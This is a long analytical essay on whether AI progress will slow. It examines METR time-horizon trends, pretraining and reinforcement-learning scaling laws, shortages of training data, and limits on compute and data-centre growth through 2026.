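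Later models provide the best test. Ge and colleagues give no figure for the ceiling, but a logistic curve reaches half its final height at its midpoint. By METR's figures, the frontier was 92 minutes in April 2025 and 110 minutes in July, when xAI released Grok 4. The ceiling must then be twice that, between about 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes.

METR had already published a horizon above that ceiling. It added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date, with a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. METR's David Rein explains this figure in AXRP's podcast interview *47* (2026). The list that Ge and colleagues used does not include the model. Opus 4.6 followed in February with a horizon of about 12 hours, and by November the longest horizon was about 40 hours, more than ten times the ceiling.

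METR changed its task set in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives at most 5 hours 40 minutes. That is slightly above the bottom of Opus 4.6's confidence interval, so the February result didn't quite rule out the fit, but the November result is seven times the raised ceiling. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, as Faisal notes. For the ceiling to hold, those estimates would have to be too long by a factor of about seven on average. When METR checked earlier estimates against timed attempts, four out of five were within a factor of four, and errors on individual tasks partly cancel out in the average.

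The two-component model did better, but its predictions were also too low. At METR's old seven-month pace, the horizon would have been roughly 4 hours in July 2026. From then on, each component could at most double, which limits the total to 16 hours, or 25 on the new task set. The November figure is higher than both, though a large error in the new task lengths could account for the small difference.

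METR's exponential, which has a seven-month doubling time, also fell far short of the November figure. Most forecasters underestimated progress over the 18 months to October 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). One failed logistic doesn't rule out a ceiling, and anyone can fit a new curve with a later midpoint, but a ceiling that moves up whenever a better model appears is no use as a forecast.

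### Stacked S-curves

The dates in the two-component model were wrong, but the idea behind it still holds. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about the product of several logistic curves whose midpoints are evenly spaced in time. Before the first midpoint, the product grows exponentially. Between the first and last midpoints, it keeps growing, but more slowly as one component after another levels off. After the last midpoint, the product is at a quarter or more of its final height, and it flattens. A steady rise can therefore come entirely from technologies that each level off.

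The growth rate depends on how many components are still growing fast. Suppose three equal components together double capability every 4 months. After the first levels off, doubling takes 6 months. After the second, it takes 12 months, and after the third, the doublings stop. On a logarithmic chart, the line would bend well before it went flat.

METR's line has bent towards faster growth. The theorem's version can't produce that, because all its components grow from the start and their total can only slow down. An acceleration needs a component that starts contributing later. The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted allows this, because "reasoning" contributes nothing at first and then multiplies everything else.

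Methods that arrive late also make a stall harder to predict. Suppose each new method multiplies the horizon by ten over a year and is then exhausted, and a successor has always arrived just in time. On a log scale, the chart shows a straight line with small ripples. When no successor arrives, the first months look like another ripple, much like the lull of mid-2025. Growth then stops almost suddenly, even though the gains from each method slowed gradually.

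### When processors stopped getting faster

For decades, the easiest way to make a computer processor faster was to speed up the clock that times its work. Intel's first Pentium chips ran at about 60 million ticks a second in 1993. In late 2004 a Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion, so clock speed had doubled about every two years. Intel had expected that design to reach about 10 billion eventually. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop chips reached about 6 billion in short bursts. At the old pace, their clocks would have run a thousand times faster than the Pentium 4's.

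Processor clock speeds levelled off because of heat. Smaller transistors switch faster, and as long as engineers could lower the voltage with each generation, faster chips ran no hotter. By about 2005 they couldn't lower it much further without current leaking through transistors that were supposed to be off, so from then on raising the clock speed made chips hotter.

Computers kept improving in other ways. Manufacturers put several processors on one chip and got more work out of each clock cycle. They also built chips that do many simple calculations at once, which developers later used to train neural networks. Programs that could split their work kept getting much faster, while those that had to do one step after another improved more slowly than before. Clock speeds had stopped rising within a year or two, but the effect on users ranged from no visible change to a marked slowdown.

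The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much AI progress could slow if one component stopped growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that algorithmic progress accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons and compute growth for the rest. If compute stopped growing and algorithmic progress continued unaffected, the doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about 285. That would be a severe slowdown, but horizons would still more than double every year.

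When clock speeds levelled off, chip designers already knew other ways to improve performance and had plenty of transistors to use for them. AI developers may or may not have equally good alternatives when a method stops producing gains, which weakens the comparison.

### Every exponential ends, but when?

Ge and colleagues make the strong general point that nothing grows exponentially forever, and that extrapolating METR's line means predicting that breakthroughs will keep arriving on time. Breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but nothing guarantees the next one. METR's reply that growth shows no sign of slowing doesn't answer this, because a logistic curve also shows hardly any sign of slowing until it is close to its midpoint.

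An equally strong counterargument is that it was also true in 2019, 2022 and 2025 that the exponential had to end eventually, but anyone who therefore predicted a stall within a year would have been wrong each time. We can't work out when growth will end just from knowing that it must, so anyone forecasting a plateau has to identify a particular limit and show that it is close. They can't do that by fitting a curve to early data.

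The disagreement matters more the further ahead someone needs to forecast. In the invented example with a ceiling of 200 hours, suppose a forecaster in November 2026 assumes that the 40-hour horizon will keep doubling every 3.6 months. The forecast for March 2027 is 80 hours, and the actual horizon is 67. For November 2027, the forecast is about 400 hours against an actual 143. For November 2028, it is about 4,000 against 192, roughly twentyfold too high. People choosing software for the next few months can safely follow the trend. Investors in data centres that will take years to pay for themselves are relying on the part of the curve that present data constrain least. They need evidence about the causes of progress, like the heat measurements available to chip designers.

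## Diminishing returns from data and training

The limits of pretraining are better understood than those of any other source of AI progress, because a short formula describes them well. Researchers at Google's DeepMind fitted the best-known version in 2022. People usually call it the Chinchilla law, after the model its inventors trained with it:

error = floor + A/N^a + B/D^b

The error measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). It is the average of −ln(p) over a large amount of text, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The floor is error that no model can remove, because nobody can know for certain how a stranger's sentence will end. A/N^a is the extra error from the model being too small, and B/D^b is the extra error from training on too little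 text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of training data, N × D. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that the error floor is 1.7, both exponents are 0.3, and a model's limited size and limited data each add 0.1 to its error. Its developer wants to cut the error in steps of 0.04 by increasing size and data in proportion.

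| Error | Error above the floor | Compute, relative to the previous row | Compute, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 0.20 | – | 1 |
| 1.86 | 0.16 | 4.4 times | 4.4 times |
| 1.82 | 0.12 | 6.8 times | 30 times |
| 1.78 | 0.08 | 15 times | 450 times |
| 1.74 | 0.04 | About 100 times | 46,000 times |

Each step in the table lowers the error by the same amount but multiplies the cost by more than the step before. Even so, the error keeps falling as long as the developer keeps spending more and finding more text. If compute grew fivefold a year, the error above the floor would shrink by about a fifth every year, from 0.20 to 0.157 and then 0.123, with each extra dollar buying a smaller reduction.

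### Why small falls in error can matter

Most tokens are either easy or impossible to predict, and the few that require skill barely affect the average error. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a step in a calculation, and a new model cuts the error on those tokens from 3 to 1 but improves on nothing else. The average error falls by only 0.002, but the probability the model gives to the correct result rises from 5% to 37%.

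Long tasks magnify small improvements further. If a model makes a fatal mistake on 2% of steps, it has an even chance of finishing a job of 34 steps. At 1%, it has the same chance of finishing 69 steps, and at 0.5%, 138. If the mistake rate fell by the same proportion every year, the time horizon would therefore grow exponentially, even though each fall was smaller than the one before. This calculation is simplified, since real models can notice some mistakes and fix them. The scaling law also doesn't guarantee that mistakes on useful work will fall along with the average error. But the calculation explains how METR's chart can rise steeply even as returns on error diminish.

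Developers slowed the growth of pretraining for a while. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calls this "a pause, not a halt" and attributes it to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Neither cause implies that the scaling law had failed.

### How much human text is left

The data term in the formula shrinks only if developers find more text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people existed, and that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, gave a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

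The tenfold uncertainty in the stock of text shifts the date of a shortage by only a few years, because demand grows so quickly. Suppose a leading model trains on 30 trillion tokens and compute grows fivefold a year. If developers split that growth evenly between model size and data, they need about 2.2 times as much text each year. They would need 100 trillion tokens in a year and a half, 300 trillion in just under three years, and 1,000 trillion in a little over four. Doubling the stock would delay the shortage by about ten months.

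New writing won't keep up with the demand for training text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the amount of text on the web grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially. Developers also often train fairly small models on more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla scaling law, because small models are cheaper to run, and this uses up the available text sooner.

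Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, still cites the 2026 to 2032 range. It also reports that leading researchers think high-quality text has already run out. Both claims can be true if high-quality text is only a small part of the total. Epoch AI's figure excludes private text, such as company records.

If text ran out and nothing replaced it, pretraining would plateau, according to the formula. Suppose the developer in the invented example can increase data at most tenfold. The data term falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and stays there, so the model's error can't fall below 1.75, however large the model becomes. With unlimited data, the floor would be 1.70.

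Experiments suggest that enlarging only the model could give even worse results than that. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested the standard methods on a fixed 200 million tokens. Larger models did not do significantly better, even after tuning, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The formula has no term for larger models doing worse. The test used less than a millionth of Epoch AI's estimated stock, so the exact sizes don't carry over to frontier models.

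### Repeated, synthetic and purpose-built data

The cheapest alternative to collecting new text is reusing old text. In the same experiments, repeating the data lowered the error at first, but too many repetitions caused overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples and gets worse at predicting anything else. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the Chinchilla law by converting reused data into an equivalent amount of fresh data. That amount levels off at a point that depends on the model's size and how much text it has per parameter. Repetition therefore delays the limit, but Epoch AI's figure of 300 trillion tokens already accounts for this, so repetition does not provide a further way past it.

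Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that synthetic data, which AI systems generate, can make up for a shortage of human text in pretraining. Mixing synthetic data with human text can speed up training, sometimes five to ten times, but the finished model is no better than one trained on human text alone. Training on synthetic data alone has worked for small models and narrow tasks, but those gains haven't carried over to large general-purpose models.

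Training on synthetic data can also damage models, a problem researchers call model collapse. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare fact. A model learns from these documents and writes a thousand new ones, mentioning the fact at the same rate. There is a 37% chance that none of the new documents contains it. If none does, and the next model trains only on those documents, the fact is permanently lost, and each further generation loses more rare facts.

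Research that Stanford HAI reviews found that performance can collapse when synthetic data replaces real data, and that developers can avoid this by keeping real data in the training set. In the example, the rare fact survives if the original thousand documents remain. But adding synthetic documents to them doesn't necessarily improve the model.

Model collapse is unlikely to end AI progress. AI wrote more than half of newly published online content from January 2025, according to an estimate that Stanford HAI cites, so new copies of the web are becoming less useful for training. But developers still have their older copies. If a new model turned out worse anyway, its developer could keep selling the previous one.

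Careful data selection can reduce the amount of data needed. Stanford HAI's main example is Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly published model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4. HAI calls the two models' results comparable on several tests, which is generous. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, its chart shows Olmo 3 scoring 78.1% and Grok 4 scoring 92.7%, so Olmo got three times as many questions wrong. The result is still impressive for so small a model, but it is better evidence for cheaper AI than for advancing the frontier through data selection.

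The remaining option is to pay people to create new data. In *A Stargate for Data*, the blogger willdepue puts spending on outside data suppliers at about $7 billion a year and expects developers to spend more than $100 billion a year by 2030. Much of the money goes to reinforcement-learning tasks, each of which needs a problem, an environment to work in and a way to grade the result. Experts already write a large share of the hard tasks because ready-made mathematics and coding problems are also running low.

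Commissioned tasks can cover skills that people never wrote down, which more web text could not. But developers have to pay for each task, whereas web text was nearly free. One reader of the essay objected that companies with valuable private data have good reason to keep it, since it gives them an advantage over competitors. If willdepue is right, progress would continue field by field, at a speed that depends on how quickly developers can buy or build the data.

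### Reinforcement learning has a ceiling that moves

Reinforcement learning had no scaling law to compare with pretraining's until Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip. They fitted an S-curve with an explicit ceiling:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint/compute)^s)

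The score is the share of problems the model gets right. The midpoint is the amount of compute that produces half of the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours, and an s of 1.

| Compute (GPU-hours) | Score | Gain from the last fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 28% | – |
| 10,000 | 40% | 12 points |
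| 40,000 | 52% | 12 points |
| 160,000 | 58% | 6 points |
| 640,000 | 59% | 2 points |

After 160,000 GPU-hours, almost no amount of further training is worth paying for. A developer can predict this plateau. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours, and the curve they had fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

Some ceiling is inevitable, because no model can get more than 100% of the problems right, but these ceilings were well below 100%. With the best training recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model was on track to level off at 61% on held-out problems from the same collection it had trained on.

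But the ceiling depends on the model, the set of problems and the training recipe. In one comparison, computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it, though progress was slower at first. A larger model from Meta's Llama 4 family had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Better pretraining therefore makes reinforcement learning more productive and vice versa, so a stall in either would reduce the gains from the other.

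The experiments provide less evidence about the training that matters most commercially. Khatri and colleagues mainly reused one collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, with some coding added, and left multi-step agent tasks to future work. More problems might also raise the ceiling, but they did not measure this effect.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the levelling-off usually appears only late in training, far beyond what most researchers can afford. Before then, a straight line on a logarithmic scale fits just as well as a curve that levels off, and it implies that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, without limit. Both curves gave highly reliable forecasts for mathematics up to twice the compute used to fit them, but forecasts for coding and planning varied more. Developers can therefore plan the next doubling with some confidence,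 but they can't conclude from a good fit that later doublings will bring worthwhile gains.

### The price of ten times more

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning is an inefficient use of compute. In OpenAI's published charts for o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the model's score on AIME problems from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same improvement, so matching the effect of 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

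It was nonetheless a bargain at first, because developers started from so little. Let pretraining cost 100 units.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

Each row has ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one above, and on Ord's straight line each tenfold increase brings the same gain. The first increase adds little to the total training bill, but the third multiplies it by 5.5. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested the company had already reached the third row, where the two kinds of training cost the same. Ord thought other leading developers were close behind, and that one more tenfold increase would end the cheap gains.

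The arithmetic in the table is correct, but the ratio it uses is rough. Ord read the ratio off charts from a single company, OpenAI, which had left out the compute figures, and checked it against a few later models. The ratio also assumes that the training method stays the same. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceilings by changing a few details, and the larger model needed only a sixth of the compute, so a better method or starting model can greatly change how much compute is needed.

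Ord also warned that AI might be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, so that further gains would come mainly from longer reasoning, which raises the cost of each answer. Progress during 2026 makes this warning seem too pessimistic, but charts of the best scores can't confirm or refute it because they don't distinguish a more capable model from one that thinks for longer.

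### Was the fast trend a one-time gain?

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the faster growth of time horizons since 2024 to a single shift, in which developers moved compute into reinforcement learning. Because they started from a very low base, they could multiply that compute far faster than their total budgets. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the budget, its compute can grow only as fast as the budget does. The post therefore forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, returning to the old doubling time of seven months.

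On this view, the gain is permanent. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months leave horizons about ten times as long as two years at the old rate would have. Growth then returns to the old rate from that higher level, so progress slows but does not plateau.

So far METR's fitted trend doesn't show the slowdown, since its doubling time of about 3.6 months is close to the rate the post called temporary. But the trend covers several years, and the forecast concerns only the end of that period. The table below starts from METR's two estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with and without the publicly available tasks, and projects each nine months ahead.

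| Horizon in February | November, doubling every 7 months | November, doubling every 3.6 months | Reported in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 29 hours | 68 hours | About 40 hours |
| 7 hours 11 minutes | 18 hours | 41 hours | About 40 hours |

With the higher starting point, the 40-hour result falls between the two projections, and both are well within METR's error bars. With the lower one, it matches the fast trend almost exactly and is more than twice the slow trend's projection. One of the models behind the November figure, GPT-6 Astra, was already available in September, so progress was probably somewhat faster than a nine-month comparison implies. Overall, the evidence leans against a slowdown in 2026 but doesn't rule out a mild one.

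Readers of the post found a different hint in the 80% horizons. These grew rapidly until OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, then seemed to return to roughly their earlier slope, and Opus 4.6 fell on that slower line. This fits the one-time-gain argument well, but it could also be noise from a few models. The 80% line matters more than the 50% line to people who depend on an AI system getting things right.

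The 2027 half of the forecast is still unresolved. The reasoning behind it is strong, since no part of a budget can outgrow the whole indefinitely. Its weak point is the assumption that developers won't find another method to scale up from a small share of the budget, as they did with reinforcement learning in 2024.

### Are the gains confined to answers that can be checked?

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, so critics argue that recent gains will stay within mathematics, coding and similar fields, and that progress elsewhere has already levelled off or soon will.

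The best evidence from 2026 for this view is that models did poorly on METR's two judgement tasks, which were test design and philosophical argument. An essay by willdepue gives a reason to expect such results. It argues that OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity came from concentrated work on data and tasks for those fields, and that models are still weak mainly where data is private, expensive or missing. If reinforcement learning on some tasks improved models broadly, a company's choice of training tasks would matter much less.

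However, METR did raise its grade for models' test designs during the year, and no program can grade that skill. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years, also provides some evidence. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, its 2026 report lists the creative industries, along with mathematics and software, among the fields that AI is already transforming. Illustrations and stories have no answer key, but models' ability to produce them owes at least as much to pretraining as to reinforcement learning. A technology can also transform an industry even if it is no longer improving at that industry's work.

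The claim is too strong if it means that nothing improves without an automatic check, but the weaker claim that models improve fastest on tasks that are easy to grade holds up well. The range of tasks on which they improve quickly can also grow. willdepue expects that models would be as good at accounting, and at many legal and medical tasks, as they are at software if developers had equally thorough training data for them. That prediction has not been confirmed, and much of the planned spending on data is a bet that it is correct.

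### The AI100 panel on scaling

The first conclusion of the AI100 report, published on 10 November 2026, is that scaling (using ever more data and compute) drove the main advances of the past five years but is now "running into data and compute constraints". Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, attributes this to new high-quality data running short and the compute for frontier models costing too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

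The panel has considerable authority. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired it, and its 12 members included the well-known AI researchers Peter Norvig and Sara Hooker. But the panel was interpreting existing evidence, and the data shortage it describes is the same one that Epoch AI and Stanford HAI describe, so its judgement shouldn't count as a separate measurement. Whether compute costs too much depends on the revenue from the resulting models. The panel thinks "AI is not yet paying its way", because the benefits don't yet show up in macroeconomic data or companies' returns.

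The headline about running out of road is stronger than the panel's conclusions. Smith reports that the panel also found the pace of the past five years unprecedented and concluded that the next five should be just as surprising if that pace continues. The panel predicts that gains will come from different sources, but leaves open whether they will be smaller. Giving models more time to reason also has diminishing returns, and users pay for it with every answer.

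### Slowdown, plateau or halt

| Mechanism | Most likely effect | What could change that |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining scaling law | Slowdown | Faster growth in compute, or better algorithms |
| Shortage of human text | Plateau in pretraining if nothing replaces the text; otherwise a slowdown | Private data, better selection, or methods that learn more from each token |
| Model collapse | None at the frontier if developers keep real data | Wholesale replacement of real data |
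| The reinforcement-learning ceiling | Plateau for one model and recipe; slowdown across generations | New recipes, larger models, more varied tasks |
| The end of cheap reinforcement learning | Slowdown, possibly to the pre-2024 pace | Another method that starts from a low base |
| Dependence on checkable answers | Uneven progress, with a possible plateau in work that needs judgement | Affordable and reliable marking of such work |

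None of these mechanisms is likely to cause a sudden halt. Text runs short over several years, and the cost of reinforcement learning rises with each increase in scale, so developers have time to respond.

The risk is greater if several limits arrive together. They might, because growth in compute hastens both the shortage of text and the point where reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, and each limit makes the other worse. A stronger pretrained model makes reinforcement learning more productive, so if pretraining stalled, further gains would take more compute just when reinforcement learning already took a lot. In the earlier example of stacked S-curves, losing two of the three components tripled the doubling time, which would be a severe slowdown but not a plateau.

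## Slower growth in computing power

Pretraining and reinforcement learning both need compute to multiply every year for models to keep improving at a steady pace. Under a scaling law, going from 100,000 chips to 200,000 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000 did, so a developer that added the same number of chips each year would improve its models more and more slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Most of that growth comes from higher spending. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023.

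At that rate, a run that costs $500 million today would cost $75 billion in four years and over $3 trillion in seven. In ten years it would cost nearly $140 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. At some point, spending on AI can't grow faster than the economy, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. If the economy grew by 3% a year and chips kept improving as they do now, compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year. If chips improved by only 30% a year, the lower figure that Bengio and colleagues give, compute would grow 1.3-fold.

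### Growth rates that can't all last

| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023 to 2025 | About 4× |
| Computing power of all AI chips in the world, since 2022 | 3.3× |
| Capacity of the largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× |
| Power capacity of OpenAI's data centres, 2023 to 2025 | 3× |
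| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |

*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) gives the figure for the world's chips, and *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) gives the one for new chips. Sales of new computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, so their growth rate has since fallen by more than half. Epoch AI sees hints of a further fall, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

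Training compute can't grow fivefold a year indefinitely while the supply of new chips grows 2.5-fold. Leading developers have kept up that pace so far partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20% and their compute grew a third faster than the world total, they would have 40% by mid-2028 and about 80% by the end of 2030. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry's. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

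Training runs for frontier models have also lengthened about 1.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. It expects them to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027 (90% confidence interval 2025 to 2029), because a rival could start later than a longer run, with better chips and methods, and still finish first. Without the lengthening of runs, the 5-fold annual growth in computing power would be about 3.6-fold.

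Training compute may already be growing more slowly than fivefold a year, but this is uncertain because developers have published very little about recent runs. In July 2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was still the one for Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Had the trend continued, the largest run by then would have been five times that size. Spending on compute is easier to follow. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

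### Electricity, chips and building sites

AI computing uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and the company expects more than 10 in 2027. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for over 410 gigawatts, mostly from data centres. Demand in the state has never passed about 85 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres through satellite images and local filings, classes 311 gigawatts of the requests as phantom demand, from projects that will never be built.

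So far electricity has limited particular sites more than the industry as a whole. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a campus in New Mexico that Oracle planned to power with its own gas turbines. The turbines could not get permits in time, so Oracle switched to fuel cells in April 2026. The fuel cells still needed a new gas pipeline, and in March the state had refused to let the pipeline cross state land. SemiAnalysis expects the campus to get its first power in 2029, although in June Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027.

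Chip production can still grow quickly from one quarter to the next. The computing power of the chips Broadcom ships for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, partly because the newer chips are more powerful. Memory has been scarcer. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Gigacycle* described high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, as sold out through 2026 and possibly beyond. By November SemiAnalysis expected it to get cheaper, which suggests the shortage is easing.

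Larger increases take longer. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long a developer has to wait at each level of spending.

| Spending on compute | What the developer waits for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
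| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI argued that these lead times would slow the growth of compute even if money were plentiful. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide about the next one. Each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, so investors wait longer before each decision. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. That trend would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits would delay it until about 2035. Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect could be half as large.

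### What was built in 2026

The predicted slowdown did not happen in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute during the year, three times as much as in 2025. The size of the largest data centre kept doubling about every seven months. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, had no working chips in February 2025, but by November 2026 it had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that was state of the art in 2023.

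Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of lead times was close. Data centres of about a gigawatt now take about 2.1 years to build. But companies built many sites at once instead of waiting to see what one earned before starting the next, and some went up faster than expected. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana in late 2029 or 2030, and it now expects the site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

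News stories in April 2026 claimed that half of the data-centre capacity due in the United States that year faced delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that their own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed over six months by only about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for sites that others build and lease out. SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, so it has an interest in discrediting the alternatives, but it gave specific reasons for doubting the stories. It said they relied on a count of 5 gigawatts under construction nationwide, when satellite images showed more than that at the sites of the top two cloud companies alone. It also said that much of the "cancelled" capacity had never had equipment on order or a grid connection agreement.

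The outlook for 2027 and 2028 is weaker. If the record for the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The largest site Epoch AI lists for that date is Hyperion, at 3.7 million. A site that size takes about two years to build, so a much larger one would probably be visible from the air by now. In November, SemiAnalysis also pushed back its forecast for 5.8 gigawatts of American capacity that it had expected between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The 2025 argument may still prove correct, but later than expected.

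### What a cut to 1.6-fold growth would do

When companies stop increasing their spending on chips, their total compute keeps growing, because each year's purchases add to the chips they already have. The table below assumes that new compute had been growing 2.5-fold a year, that chips keep improving by 49% a year, and that nobody retires old ones.

| Spending on new chips | Growth of all compute, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
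|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising by about 70% a year | 2.5× | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| Stays flat | 1.89× | 1.70× | 1.62× |
| Halves, then stays flat | 1.45× | 1.46× | 1.47× |

Three years of flat spending would therefore produce compute growth of roughly 1.6-fold a year. The effect on AI progress is easier to see in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because the contributions of compute and algorithms can then be added. Fivefold growth in compute is 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, and 1.6-fold growth is 0.20. Algorithmic progress is assumed to be 3.5-fold a year, or 0.54 orders of magnitude.

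| | Compute | Algorithms | Total per year | Share of the old pace | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.70 | 0.54 | 1.24 | 100% | 3.6 months |
| Compute slows, algorithms unaffected | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 60% | 6 months |
| Algorithms slow in proportion | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 29% | 12 months |

The last row applies if researchers need ever more compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. Horizons now grow about tenfold a year. They would grow fourfold a year in the middle row and twofold in the last, so after three years the horizon would be about eight times as long in the middle row as in the last. Starting instead from METR's older pace, a doubling every seven months, the doubling times would be about 12 and 24 months. In both rows, growth would slow but not stop.

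### Do better algorithms need more compute?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the case for the last row. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and efficiency improves only as fast as developers can run experiments. After an adjustment period, this gives

growth of horizon = k × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

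Here k is how strongly the horizon responds to compute, and r is how much algorithmic progress the experiments yield. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this on two families of openly published models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family come in several sizes but use nearly the same training methods, so the differences between them show the effect of compute alone. Plotted against compute on logarithmic scales, the horizon followed a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, growing about 2.8 times as long with ten times more compute. The line flattened somewhat at the top. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence limited, and it doesn't test their most important assumption, that algorithmic progress depends on compute. Compute and algorithms both improved steadily from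 2019 to 2025, so history alone can't show whether one caused the other.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute stays on trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly after that. The projected date for a one-month horizon at 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033, and the date at 80% success moved back seven years. Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow years. When they allowed for the flattening at the top of their line, even a one-week horizon at 50% success slipped by seven years instead of two.

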